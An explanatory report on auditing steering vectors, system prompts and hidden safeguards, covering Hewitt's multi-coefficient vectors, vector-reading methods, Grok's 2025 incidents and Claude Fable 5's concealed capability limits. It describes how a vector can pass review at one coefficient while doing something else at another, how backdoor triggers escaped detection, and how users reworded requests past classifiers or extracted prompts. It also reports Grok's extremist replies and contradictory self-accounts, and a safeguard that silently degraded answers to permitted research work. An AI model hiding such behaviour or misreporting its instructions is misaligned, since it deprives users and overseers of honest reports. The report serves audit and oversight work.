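An auditor who obtains a steering vector, whether as a file or by subtracting one set of weights from another, still needs to know what it does. Operators usually label a vector with a term such as "formality" or "negative sentiment". *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a vector that no single label fits. Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University who also worked on the neologism study, trained it to steer a model toward four different tasks, depending on the coefficient.

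The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activations. Hewitt tests two parts of it, as worded by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The first is that a vector's length represents intensity, so a larger coefficient on a formality vector should give more formal text. The second is that concepts combine by addition, so adding a formality vector to a French vector should give formal French. Hewitt argues that researchers test both ideas as claims but have also come to hold them as intuitions.

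### Four coefficients and one sum

Hewitt fitted the vectors with gradient descent, using examples of the wanted responses. The objective rewards the vector for making those responses likely, and a KL penalty discourages it from changing the model's predictions too much. For four tasks, an objective of this type has the form

$$v_1 = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{4} \Big( -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_i}\big[\log P(y \mid x;\, \alpha_i v)\big] + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}_i \Big)$$

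Here $D_i$ contains requests $x$ and desired responses $y$ for task $i$, and $P(y \mid x; \alpha_i v)$ is the probability of the response when the server adds $\alpha_i v$ to the activations. $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the penalty for task $i$, weighted by $\lambda$.

One of the four tasks is to make the model's responses negative in sentiment, as judged by a language model. One prompt, for example, asks for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Hewitt used positive sentiment in an earlier study but switched because ordinary responses already lean positive, so a vector would get credit for something the model does anyway.

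With the finished vector, each of the four coefficients steers the model toward only its own task. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well for one task. Their sum steers for a third, unrelated task. The experiments used common language models and steering goals.

Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a later layer has three neurons that respond to $x$, the size of the activation along $v$. Each neuron outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it, and the layer combines them as

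$$f(x) = \max(0, x-2) - 2\max(0, x-3) + \max(0, x-4)$$

The result is 1 at $x = 3$ and zero at 2 and below or at 4 and above, so these neurons have an effect at a coefficient of 3 but not at 5. Adding two vectors works in a similar way. A neuron that computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ stays at zero when either vector contributes 1 alone and switches on when both do. These neurons are made up, but a real layer has thousands of neurons. The model's weights stay fixed during the fitting, so gradient descent only has to find directions along which existing neurons switch on and off in the right places.

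### Do ordinary vectors behave like this?

Hewitt rejects the objection that this vector is strange only because it came from a search for strange vectors, and that one computed by averaging and subtracting the model's real activations might be more natural. Hewitt argues that averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that nobody has a precise definition of "natural" that would exclude these counterexamples. Hewitt also points out that vectors fitted by gradient descent steer better and damage the text less, so a rule that covered only averaged vectors would leave out the better ones.

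The experiments show that such vectors exist, but not how common they are among everyday steering vectors. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Diallo and colleagues' tests of different coefficients on their emotion vectors suggest that moderate scaling often does roughly what people expect.

Who is right matters less to an auditor, who can't tell from a vector's numbers alone how it was fitted. Fitted vectors work better, so operators have a good reason to deploy them. But someone with bad intentions could train a vector to make replies polite at a coefficient of 2 and do something else at 5, then show reviewers only the first setting. This would resemble the soft prompt that ranks résumés unfairly but has a harmless-looking projection.

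### Reviewing strengths and combinations

Hewitt's result means that the coefficient belongs in the description of the behavior as well as in the minimum record. For example, "formality at a coefficient of 2, tested from 1.5 to 2.5" gives a reviewer the setting and tested range that "formality vector" leaves out. Tests at 1 and 5 would not show what happens at 3, because the toy function above is zero at both ends.

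This is a problem for any setup where the strength can vary. The IBM plug-in lets individual requests override the default coefficient, so the operator would have to reject values outside the tested range. Neuronpedia's multiplying method and Astra's edit to Qwen recompute the strength for every token, so a single reply may use many effective coefficients. A reviewer would need to measure which ones occur in real traffic.

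Reviewing two vectors separately also doesn't show what their sum will do. An operator with ten approved vectors has 45 possible pairs. If each vector has three approved strengths, there are 405 combinations to test, not counting combinations of three or more vectors. An operator with a small catalog could test them all, but it would be simpler for the server to allow only reviewed combinations. Hewitt advises expecting a network to respond to any intervention in complicated ways, and putting the effort into strong evaluations.

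### Turning a vector into words

An auditor could try to avoid some of this testing by translating the vector into words, as others have tried to do with soft prompts. One way is to break the vector into features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and read their labels. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested this on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, with 950 concepts and four ways of making steering vectors. If a vector encodes its concept, the concept's features should appear in the breakdown. They appeared among the top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

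Newer methods use a language model as the reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of models at Anthropic. The first, the verbalizer, is a copy of the model under study. It receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It receives only the description and produces a vector. Training pushes that vector toward the original activation $h$:

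$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)} \big[ \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2 \big]$$

Here $AV$ is the verbalizer, $AR$ is the reconstructor, and $z$ is the description. Omitting something important from the description makes the reconstruction worse, so the verbalizer learns to include it.

The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never been given a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding. The researchers therefore first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty to keep the verbalizer's language from drifting. The reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage, and 60% to 80% by the end of training.

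The descriptions often get details wrong. Given text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting themes over specific claims, and they give more weight to claims that recur across neighboring tokens. They can also compare a description with the text that produced the activation. Neither check works for a steering vector, which has no neighboring tokens or source text. An auditor could sample several descriptions and look for agreement, but the verbalizer might repeat the same mistake.

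Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a description is true. An Alignment Forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that started from entirely implausible summaries. The finished autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as one started from plausible summaries, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The readable, sensible tone of a normal description therefore depends a lot on the starting summaries that Claude wrote.

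The reconstructor can also make steering vectors from text. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would end in "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of its activation at the line break and changed every reference to rabbits into one to mice. They converted both versions into vectors, subtracted the original from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then dropped "rabbit" about half the time, often ending on "mouse" or "house" instead. *VERS* (2026) uses the same procedure to steer a reasoning model, adding a fixed vector at paragraph breaks. The two descriptions used to make a vector are a written record of what its maker intended.

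### Text that activates a vector

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, train a model to write examples in place of descriptions. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. It receives a vector $v$ and writes a short text $x$, which the original model then processes. The score is the highest cosine between $v$ and any token's activation $h_t(x)$:

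$$s(v, x) = \max_{t} \; \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The MAEM starts as a copy of the original model. It is trained first on vectors paired with matching texts, then on the score itself.

Anyone who can read the original model's activations can check whether the text activates the vector by running the text through the model once. On activations from text outside the training data, the MAEM's first attempt reached an average cosine of 0.80 and the best of 64 attempts reached 0.87, compared with 0.60 for the best passage in 10 million tokens of web text. These cosines are measured after subtracting the average activation, which all texts share. The check doesn't show which aspect of the text is responsible, so a reader still has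 to guess.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested how well each method identifies the concept behind a steering vector, using Qwen3.6-27B. They computed one set of vectors as the difference between averages over 48 texts that showed each concept and 48 that did not. They fitted the other set by gradient descent, for behaviors from a test collection Anthropic had published. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, saw up to eight texts from one method and picked the concept from ten candidates, so guessing would score about 10%.

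| Source of the texts | Averaged vectors, 334 concepts (%) | Fitted vectors, 119 behaviors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| J-lens, which ranks vocabulary tokens for a vector | 85.3 | 71.4 |
| Search of 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| Output of the model steered with the vector | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| New examples of the concept itself | 99.4 | 99.2 |
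| Untrained copy of the model | 19.5 | 13.2 |

The MAEM and the autoencoder performed about equally well, and the MAEM's texts are a quarter as long. On the fitted vectors, reading the steered model's output worked as well as either and needs no special reader. A real audit is harder than this test because the auditor isn't given ten candidates that include the right answer.

The MAEM had more trouble with hidden triggers. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained 48 small weight edits that make a model produce a few related words after a trigger. Like Astra's edit, each consists of two vectors, one that detects the trigger and one that writes the response. The trigger was a topical word such as "Norway" in 32 of the edits and a three-digit code in the other 16. For topical words, 69% of the MAEM's texts named the trigger when the experimenters picked the better of $v$ and $-v$. An auditor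 would have to try both, which lowers the figure to 35%, probably still enough to notice a word that keeps coming up. For the codes the figure was zero, so a backdoor triggered by "864" would have stayed hidden. Web search did little better on the codes, at 5%.

### Access, and the missing coefficient

Building either reader requires a full copy of the model's weights, so outsiders can build one for an open model, but only the developer can build one for a closed model.

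| Method | To build | To use on a vector | To check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | Full weights | The trained verbalizer | The reconstructor, which is a weak check |
| MAEM | Full weights | The trained MAEM | Reading activations in the original model |
| Reading steered output | Nothing | Changing activations | Comparing it with unsteered output |

Once someone has built a reader, others can use it without repeating the training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released autoencoders for several open models, which people can try on Neuronpedia. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also released their MAEM. A developer could host a reader for a closed model and let auditors submit vectors, but the auditors would have to trust that the reader was sound.

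Neither reader solves Hewitt's problem, because both discard the vector's length. The autoencoder scales every activation to length one and then multiplies it by a constant. The MAEM rescales the vector to match the size of its own activations at the point where it goes in. For any positive coefficient,

$$\frac{\alpha v}{\lVert \alpha v \rVert} = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

so Hewitt's vector looks identical to these readers at all four coefficients. A description might mention one of the four tasks or several, but it can't match them to their strengths. An auditor could instead give the reader the steered activation $h + \alpha v$ for each coefficient in use. Those four vectors do point in different directions, so the reader would at least have something to distinguish. Whether it would name the right tasks is a question for an experiment.

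Finding text that activates a vector is also different from finding out what adding the vector does. A text about the corner shop can produce activations that line up with $v$ at layer 42, but the model's behavior depends on what the later layers do with the steered activation. Steering can put a model into states that no prompt produces, and then the text with the closest activations may be a poor guide to the vector's effect.

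### Whether the effect belongs to the concept

Even if the operator's records are complete, the vector has a sensible label, and the zero test shows that it caused a change in behavior, another vector might have caused the same change. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) uses the term "attribution specificity" for the stronger claim that the effect comes from the labeled direction in particular and is larger than comparable vectors produce.

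They preregistered their tests, fixing the thresholds and statistics before seeing the results. They mainly tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. The vector is the average of the differences $d_i$ between the activations of paired examples. The score was how strongly the model favored the intended answer in a forced choice, averaged over 128 questions.

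A fair comparison needs control vectors that disturb the model by the same amount. Luo and colleagues ran each vector on unrelated, neutral prompts and adjusted its coefficient until the KL divergence from the unsteered model was about 0.1. They never used the behavior score to set a coefficient. Giving the vectors equal length wouldn't guarantee equal disturbance, since the model is much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

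They made 320 control vectors of each of three types. Random controls point anywhere. Subspace controls are random combinations of the eight directions in which the activations vary most. Sign-randomized controls use the same paired examples as the real vector, but flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to add or subtract its difference:

$$v_{\text{control}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

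Sign-randomized controls are built the same way as the real vector but without the consistent label, so Luo and colleagues expected them to be the hardest to beat. The real vector had to beat each type of control on both average effect and effect on the questions where it did worst. The real vector's average effect was 4.23.

| Control type | Effect that 95% of controls stayed below | Controls that beat the real vector | Average effect | Worst questions | Controls with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
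|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | Pass | Fail | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | Pass | Fail | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | Fail | Fail | 25.3% |

The real vector failed the full test. On seven of the 128 questions, it moved the score by at least 1.5 in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues caution that they never measured how often a good vector would pass the worst-questions test, so this failure leaves the claim unproven but not refuted.

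The last column shows what they call alignment leakage. The sign-randomized controls were supposed to lose the concept, but a quarter of them still pointed largely the same way as the real vector. All four that beat it had cosines above 0.8. The extreme case shows why. If every pair had exactly the same difference $d$, adding and subtracting copies of it at random would give some multiple of $d$, and after rescaling, the control would be either the real vector or its exact opposite. Using more pairs doesn't fix this. Luo and colleagues predict the spread of the cosines with

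$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

where $u$ is the real vector scaled to length one and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. For this vector $A$ was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation of the cosines was 0.58. They worked this out after the main test and left its verdict unchanged. The leakage doesn't make the comparison invalid, but a vector that narrowly loses to near-copies of itself has failed a different test from one that loses to unrelated vectors.

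Among the 960 controls, random vectors achieved 26.5% of the effect on average, so almost any disturbance of the same size would have produced about a quarter of it. Controls with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector, which are mostly different from it, achieved 73%. The exact opposite of the vector moved the score by −3.90, so the direction clearly matters. But crediting the change to "the honesty direction" in a record goes further than these numbers support, since a wide range of neighboring vectors would have produced most of the same effect.

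A vector that makes the model continue English text in French passed the full test in both Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and one meant to reduce toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. But none of these results held under a further check that allowed for a small violation of the assumption behind the random signs.

In what may be their simplest and most useful test, Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user had the fact wrong and one in which the user had it right. A vector that makes a model more truthful should improve the answers to mistaken users without making the answers to correct users worse. They scored two models in two ways, and the vectors improved the answers to mistaken users in all four cases but worsened the answers to correct users in three. In those three cases, the vectors may have made the models more inclined to disagree,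 whether or not the user was right. A developer who tested only mistaken users would have reported success in all four cases.

The results also depended on the measure. Qwen had the one case that passed the mirrored test, but when three people rated its free-form answers, correct facts for mistaken users rose by less than two percentage points, too little to count as an improvement. DeepSeek's rose by 17 points, which did count. On a new set of 1,024 questions, the vectors did not reliably improve forced-choice accuracy in any of three models. Most of the detailed results come from one behavior at one layer, and each applies to a single size of disturbance. Given Hewitt's result, they may not hold at twice the coefficient.

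To run any of these comparisons, an auditor needs to be able to change activations. Beyond that access, the mirrored prompts and random controls require only the vector and its settings from the operator. The sign-randomized controls require the paired texts or their saved activations, which an operator who kept only the finished vector can't supply.

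## Grok's 2025 system prompt failures

Tracing a behavior to a steering vector requires access to activations and a large set of control vectors. Tracing one to a system prompt should be easier, because the operator can delete a line of text and see what changes. Two failures of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, are examples of such tracing in a live product. People at xAI wrote the prompts by hand in ordinary English and did not optimize them, so the main difficulty was finding out which lines the model had received.

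Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. When a user types "@grok" in a post, the bot replies publicly in the same thread.

### May 2025: an unauthorized edit

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in replies on unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* describes a baseball podcast asking about a player's statistics. Grok gave them, then discussed farm attacks. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a similar answer, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

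The replies stopped within hours. Late the next day, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that the company did not say who had made the change. xAI did not publish the added text either.

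xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when a line in the prompt stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. It also promised stricter checks on prompt changes, because the person who made the edit had bypassed its review process. IT-Online lists a third measure, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

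### July 2025: old instructions in new code

Two months later, the bot praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI gave its account in a series of posts on X, which a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces. Combined with press reports, it gives this timeline:

| Date (Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 6 | xAI adds lines to the published prompt, including one about "politically incorrect" claims |
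| July 7, about 11 p.m. | A code update appends a set of old instructions to the bot's prompt |
| July 8, morning | xAI's staff notice the replies and start investigating |
| July 8, 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables the bot on X |
| July 8 | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line |
| July 11, late evening | xAI starts posting its explanation |
| July 15 | xAI restores the "politically incorrect" line |

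The update changed code that runs before the model receives the request. xAI said the language model itself was not the cause and did not name anyone responsible. The old instructions described Grok as a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" and covered matters such as tone, humor and citations.

None of the measures from May prevented this. The new checks covered only edits to the prompt, and this change was in other code. The old instructions were live overnight, and according to xAI, its staff noticed the replies only in the morning.

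### How xAI found the lines

xAI said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on the old instructions and traced the behavior to three lines. One told the bot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and to reflect them in its response. The last began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

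According to xAI, these lines led the bot to reinforce whatever a thread already contained and to ignore its other values in order to be engaging. If a user's post was hateful, matching its tone meant writing a hateful reply. This explanation is plausible. A reviewer could easily have missed the problem, since the first line might have worried someone, but the other two would look normal in a customer-service prompt.

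Outsiders can't check the result, however, because xAI did not report which threads it used, how many replies it collected or how often they were extremist with and without each line. The exact wording of the instructions is also uncertain. The list of appended instructions has "You tell like it is", while the list of operative lines has "You tell it like it is". The statement also quotes an instruction to "follow the tone and context", which is in neither list. These are probably copying errors, but anyone repeating the ablation would have to guess which version the model received.

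A larger gap concerns the line from July 6. It told the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them. When the old instructions came back the next night, the bot had both. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, a copy of a report by the technology site The Verge, points out that the two sets of lines were separate. That leaves four cases to compare:

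| | Without the old instructions | With the old instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Without the July 6 line | Before July 6 | Not reported |
| With the July 6 line | July 6 to 7 | July 7 to 8, the extremist replies |

Deleting the old instructions moves the bot from the lower right cell to the lower left. If the replies then stop, the old instructions were necessary, but they may have been necessary only in combination with the July 6 line. In that case, deleting that line would also have stopped the replies. Testing the upper right cell, which has the old instructions without the July 6 line, would settle the question, but xAI did not report such a test.

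Some evidence suggests that the July 6 line was not enough by itself to make Grok praise Hitler. The Fortune article *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes partisan replies after the published change but no praise for Hitler. xAI restored the line a week later, so the company presumably considered it safe without the old instructions.

xAI then deleted the appended instructions and rebuilt the system around the bot. It simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the replies to confirm that the problem was gone, and it added monitoring and checks before release. Later failures still occurred. In March 2026, X was investigating new racist posts by Grok, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

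### What a published prompt leaves out

xAI was already publishing its prompts when the July incident happened, but if its account is right, people who read the published file blamed the wrong lines. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change to the public prompt explained the rightward shift. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) and Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also connected the antisemitic replies to that change. This was a reasonable inference from the only text they had.

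The programmer Simon Willison then searched the published history for the line about people who are politically correct and reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that it was not there. At least one of the other old instructions had been public, since the Associated Press found "You are extremely skeptical" on GitHub in May. Willison also notes that xAI updated the repository by hand, and recommends updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Automatic updates would prevent delays, but they would have revealed the July change only if the software had published the final text after all the code had run.

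The files are templates that code fills in for each request. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces the ones from May. In the template for the Grok 3 chat assistant, a line about searching the web appears unless a setting disables search, and lines about remembering past conversations appear only if memory is on. Those two settings alone can produce four prompts, and ten independent on/off settings could produce 1,024. To explain a reply, an auditor needs both the template and the settings for that request.

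Some behavior does not come from any line of the prompt. When Grok 4 came out in July, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although nothing in its published prompt told it to (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*). xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for what its maker thought. xAI also said that when users asked for the model's surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) quotes both explanations. xAI responded by adding a line that told the model to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Someone who read the prompt later could see the fix and might guess the problem, but the cause was in the model's training and its search results.

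Changes to the weights or activations would also leave the prompt file unchanged, as with the steering that Anthropic later hid in Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports tests in April, before the May incident, in which Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The article suggests fine-tuning or adjusted output probabilities as the cause. The evidence is weak, because Grok's answers also depend on what it finds online. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

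### Anthropic's published prompts

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024, starting with versions dated July 12. Willison (2026) had a coding agent turn this archive into a version history, with each prompt filed under its publication date, which makes the changes between two models easy to see.

Anthropic acknowledges that its archive is incomplete. For current models, *System prompts* publishes one version of the core prompt, which Anthropic uses in some chats with web search turned off. The company does not publish the versions it uses in chats with web search on and in some other chats. An older copy of the page lacks this warning, so a reader could have assumed the published prompt was complete. The published prompts also don't apply to Anthropic's API, where operators write their own.

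Users have extracted more text from Claude directly. In May 2025 Ásgeir Thor Johnson got it to reveal its system prompt, according to Breunig, who analyzed the result. Platformer gives the prompt's length as 17,000 words and describes many "hotfixes", short passages that address problems found after release. One was an instruction to treat Trump as president, because Claude's training data ended before he took office. An extracted prompt can be wrong, since a model may invent or alter text. If separate conversations produced the same long passage word for word, invention would be unlikely, but the extraction could still be incomplete.

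Neither company's page proves which prompt was running at a given moment, so a user cannot check whether the published text was used for a particular reply. An outside auditor could check this if the company logged the complete prompt with every request and gave the auditor access to the logs.

### What outsiders could have established

In May, outsiders could learn a lot from Grok's replies. CNBC reproduced the behavior from several accounts, which ruled out faked screenshots and a problem with one user's settings. Golbeck noticed that the answers made nearly identical points, though chatbot output normally varies, and concluded that someone had "hard-coded" them.

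The mechanism was harder to identify. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that a system prompt was the most likely cause, because a change to the weights would take longer and would probably affect only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but thought steering of the kind behind Golden Gate Claude or botched fine-tuning could be responsible. Text access alone could not rule out steering or fine-tuning.

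Grok's conflicting answers did not establish why it kept bringing up "white genocide." On the Wednesday, it told users that it had instructions to address the topic. By Thursday morning, it was telling CNBC that it had no such programming. It later attributed the behavior to a fine-tuning update in a reply to Mediaite (*Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'*, 2025). Some of its answers cited posts and news reports about the incident, so it may have been repeating other people's guesses.

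The most specific evidence came from Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, who got Grok to print what it presented as its instructions, including, according to Futurism, one to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real". Someone could have tested this text by using it as a system prompt through xAI's API and asking about a dog show. If the model had brought up South Africa, the test would have shown that the text was sufficient to cause the behavior, but not that xAI's server was using it.

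The New York Times later used this kind of replay to measure political slant. Its reporters used the API to run prompts from different times on 41 questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right and about a third had moved to the left, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses, without these prompts, gave more neutral answers. The results are good evidence that the prompts affected the slant, and the Times needed only the published text and a paid API from xAI to get them.

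The same method could have shown in July that the public file was incomplete. An outsider could have run the published prompt on the threads that produced the worst replies. If the model had answered normally, the July 6 line would have seemed insufficient to explain those replies. The outsider could also have tested the private chat tab, since xAI said the fault affected only the bot on X. Normal answers there would have suggested a problem in the bot's own prompt or code, although the tab also lacked the surrounding thread, which could have explained the difference.

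Outsiders could not have recovered the exact text of the old instructions this way, or the time of the code update. X also removed many of the replies after both incidents, so an outsider who had not saved the threads would have had few test inputs to replay.

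## Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Grok's failures became public because the replies were bizarre. Users are much less likely to notice an intervention that only makes some answers a little worse. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its newest model, Claude Fable 5, had a safeguard of this kind, and dropped it within two days.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but adds extra safeguards for general release. Most of these are classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. If a classifier flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as an attempt to train another model on Claude's output, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

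### The June 9 wording

Anthropic handled requests for help with developing frontier language models differently, as it explained in a short passage of Fable 5's system card, a 319-page report on the model's tests and risks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* places the passage on page 13. Anthropic has since replaced it, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original. The passage covered subjects such as pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would keep answering such requests itself, but the safeguards would limit its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" and would "not be visible to the user".

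Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. They would affect a much larger share of those organizations' own traffic. If 0.1% of organizations received nearly all the interventions and sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, the figure would have been about 3%.

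Some press accounts describe a different mechanism. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, writes that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes it as quietly rerouting requests to one. But Anthropic wrote in the original card that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. The confusion is understandable because Anthropic later introduced a switch to a weaker model.

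In the card, Anthropic said it restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it expected some customers to ignore the ban. A spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company also didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimize their chips.

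### The case for hiding a safeguard

None of those reasons explains why the safeguard had to be hidden. Anthropic gave its explanation with its apology, which *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. With a hidden safeguard, it said, it could target more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner.

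The argument is easier to follow with a simple classifier that gives each request $x$ a score $c(x)$ and flags it when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. With a visible safeguard, an attacker learns at once whether a request got through and can reword it until one does. Suppose this lowers the score of a forbidden request by $\Delta$. To keep catching it, the provider has to lower the threshold to $\tau - \Delta$, and the classifier then also flags every harmless request with a score in the range

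$$\tau - \Delta \le c(x) < \tau$$

If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker doesn't know which wording worked, so $\Delta$ stays smaller and fewer harmless requests fall in that range.

Fable 5's users soon started looking for such wordings. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one who said the model would help with interpretability research as long as he mentioned safety every six words and never wrote "improve". Mowshowitz presumes most such posts were jokes, but the method is real.

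Anthropic's figures somewhat support the claim that the hidden safeguards were narrow. According to a launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no visible fallback, so the visible safeguards may have fired in up to 5% of sessions. The hidden ones were supposed to affect 0.03% of traffic. The comparison is rough because sessions and traffic are different units, and because more people ask about biology than about pretraining pipelines.

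Hiding a safeguard slows an attacker down but doesn't stop one who can measure results. Suppose the safeguard lowers the success rate on a set of coding tasks from 80% to 60%. Someone comparing two wordings would need about 80 attempts with each to detect the difference at the usual statistical thresholds. With a visible safeguard, one attempt is enough. Well-funded laboratories, the main target of the hidden safeguards, could easily run 160 attempts. An honest customer would have to run the same test to check a suspected problem, but has much less reason to think of doing so.

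### The objections and the reversal

Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued against the restriction, saying that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else's use of it, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the restriction would also hold back people applying AI to diseases such as Alzheimer's. Both comments appear in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

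Nathan Lambert, who researches open models and writes Interconnects, objected mainly to the secrecy. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI", and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier with a visible downgrade, as it did for biology. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behavior. Understanding AI reports a more practical worry, that academics couldn't benchmark the model properly.

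Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was entitled to restrict this work, but he criticizes the secrecy. He argues that once people knew about the policy, its effects were no longer narrow. The safeguard might fire on only 0.03% of requests, but it does much wider damage if the users behind 3% of requests suspect it whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. He would prefer a visible safeguard that fires ten times as often, since the worst result would be an answer from Opus 4.8.

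He also correctly points out that every AI company inhibits some outputs in ways that users can't see, usually through training. But training changes the model for everyone, so researchers can study the result and compare findings. The Fable 5 safeguard applied only to selected requests, so two customers comparing results could have been using differently modified models without knowing it.

Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologized and called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while the company improved its classifiers. The restriction itself stayed in place. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Lambert credited the company with changing course quickly but said it had not fully repaired the broken trust.

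### The three methods compared

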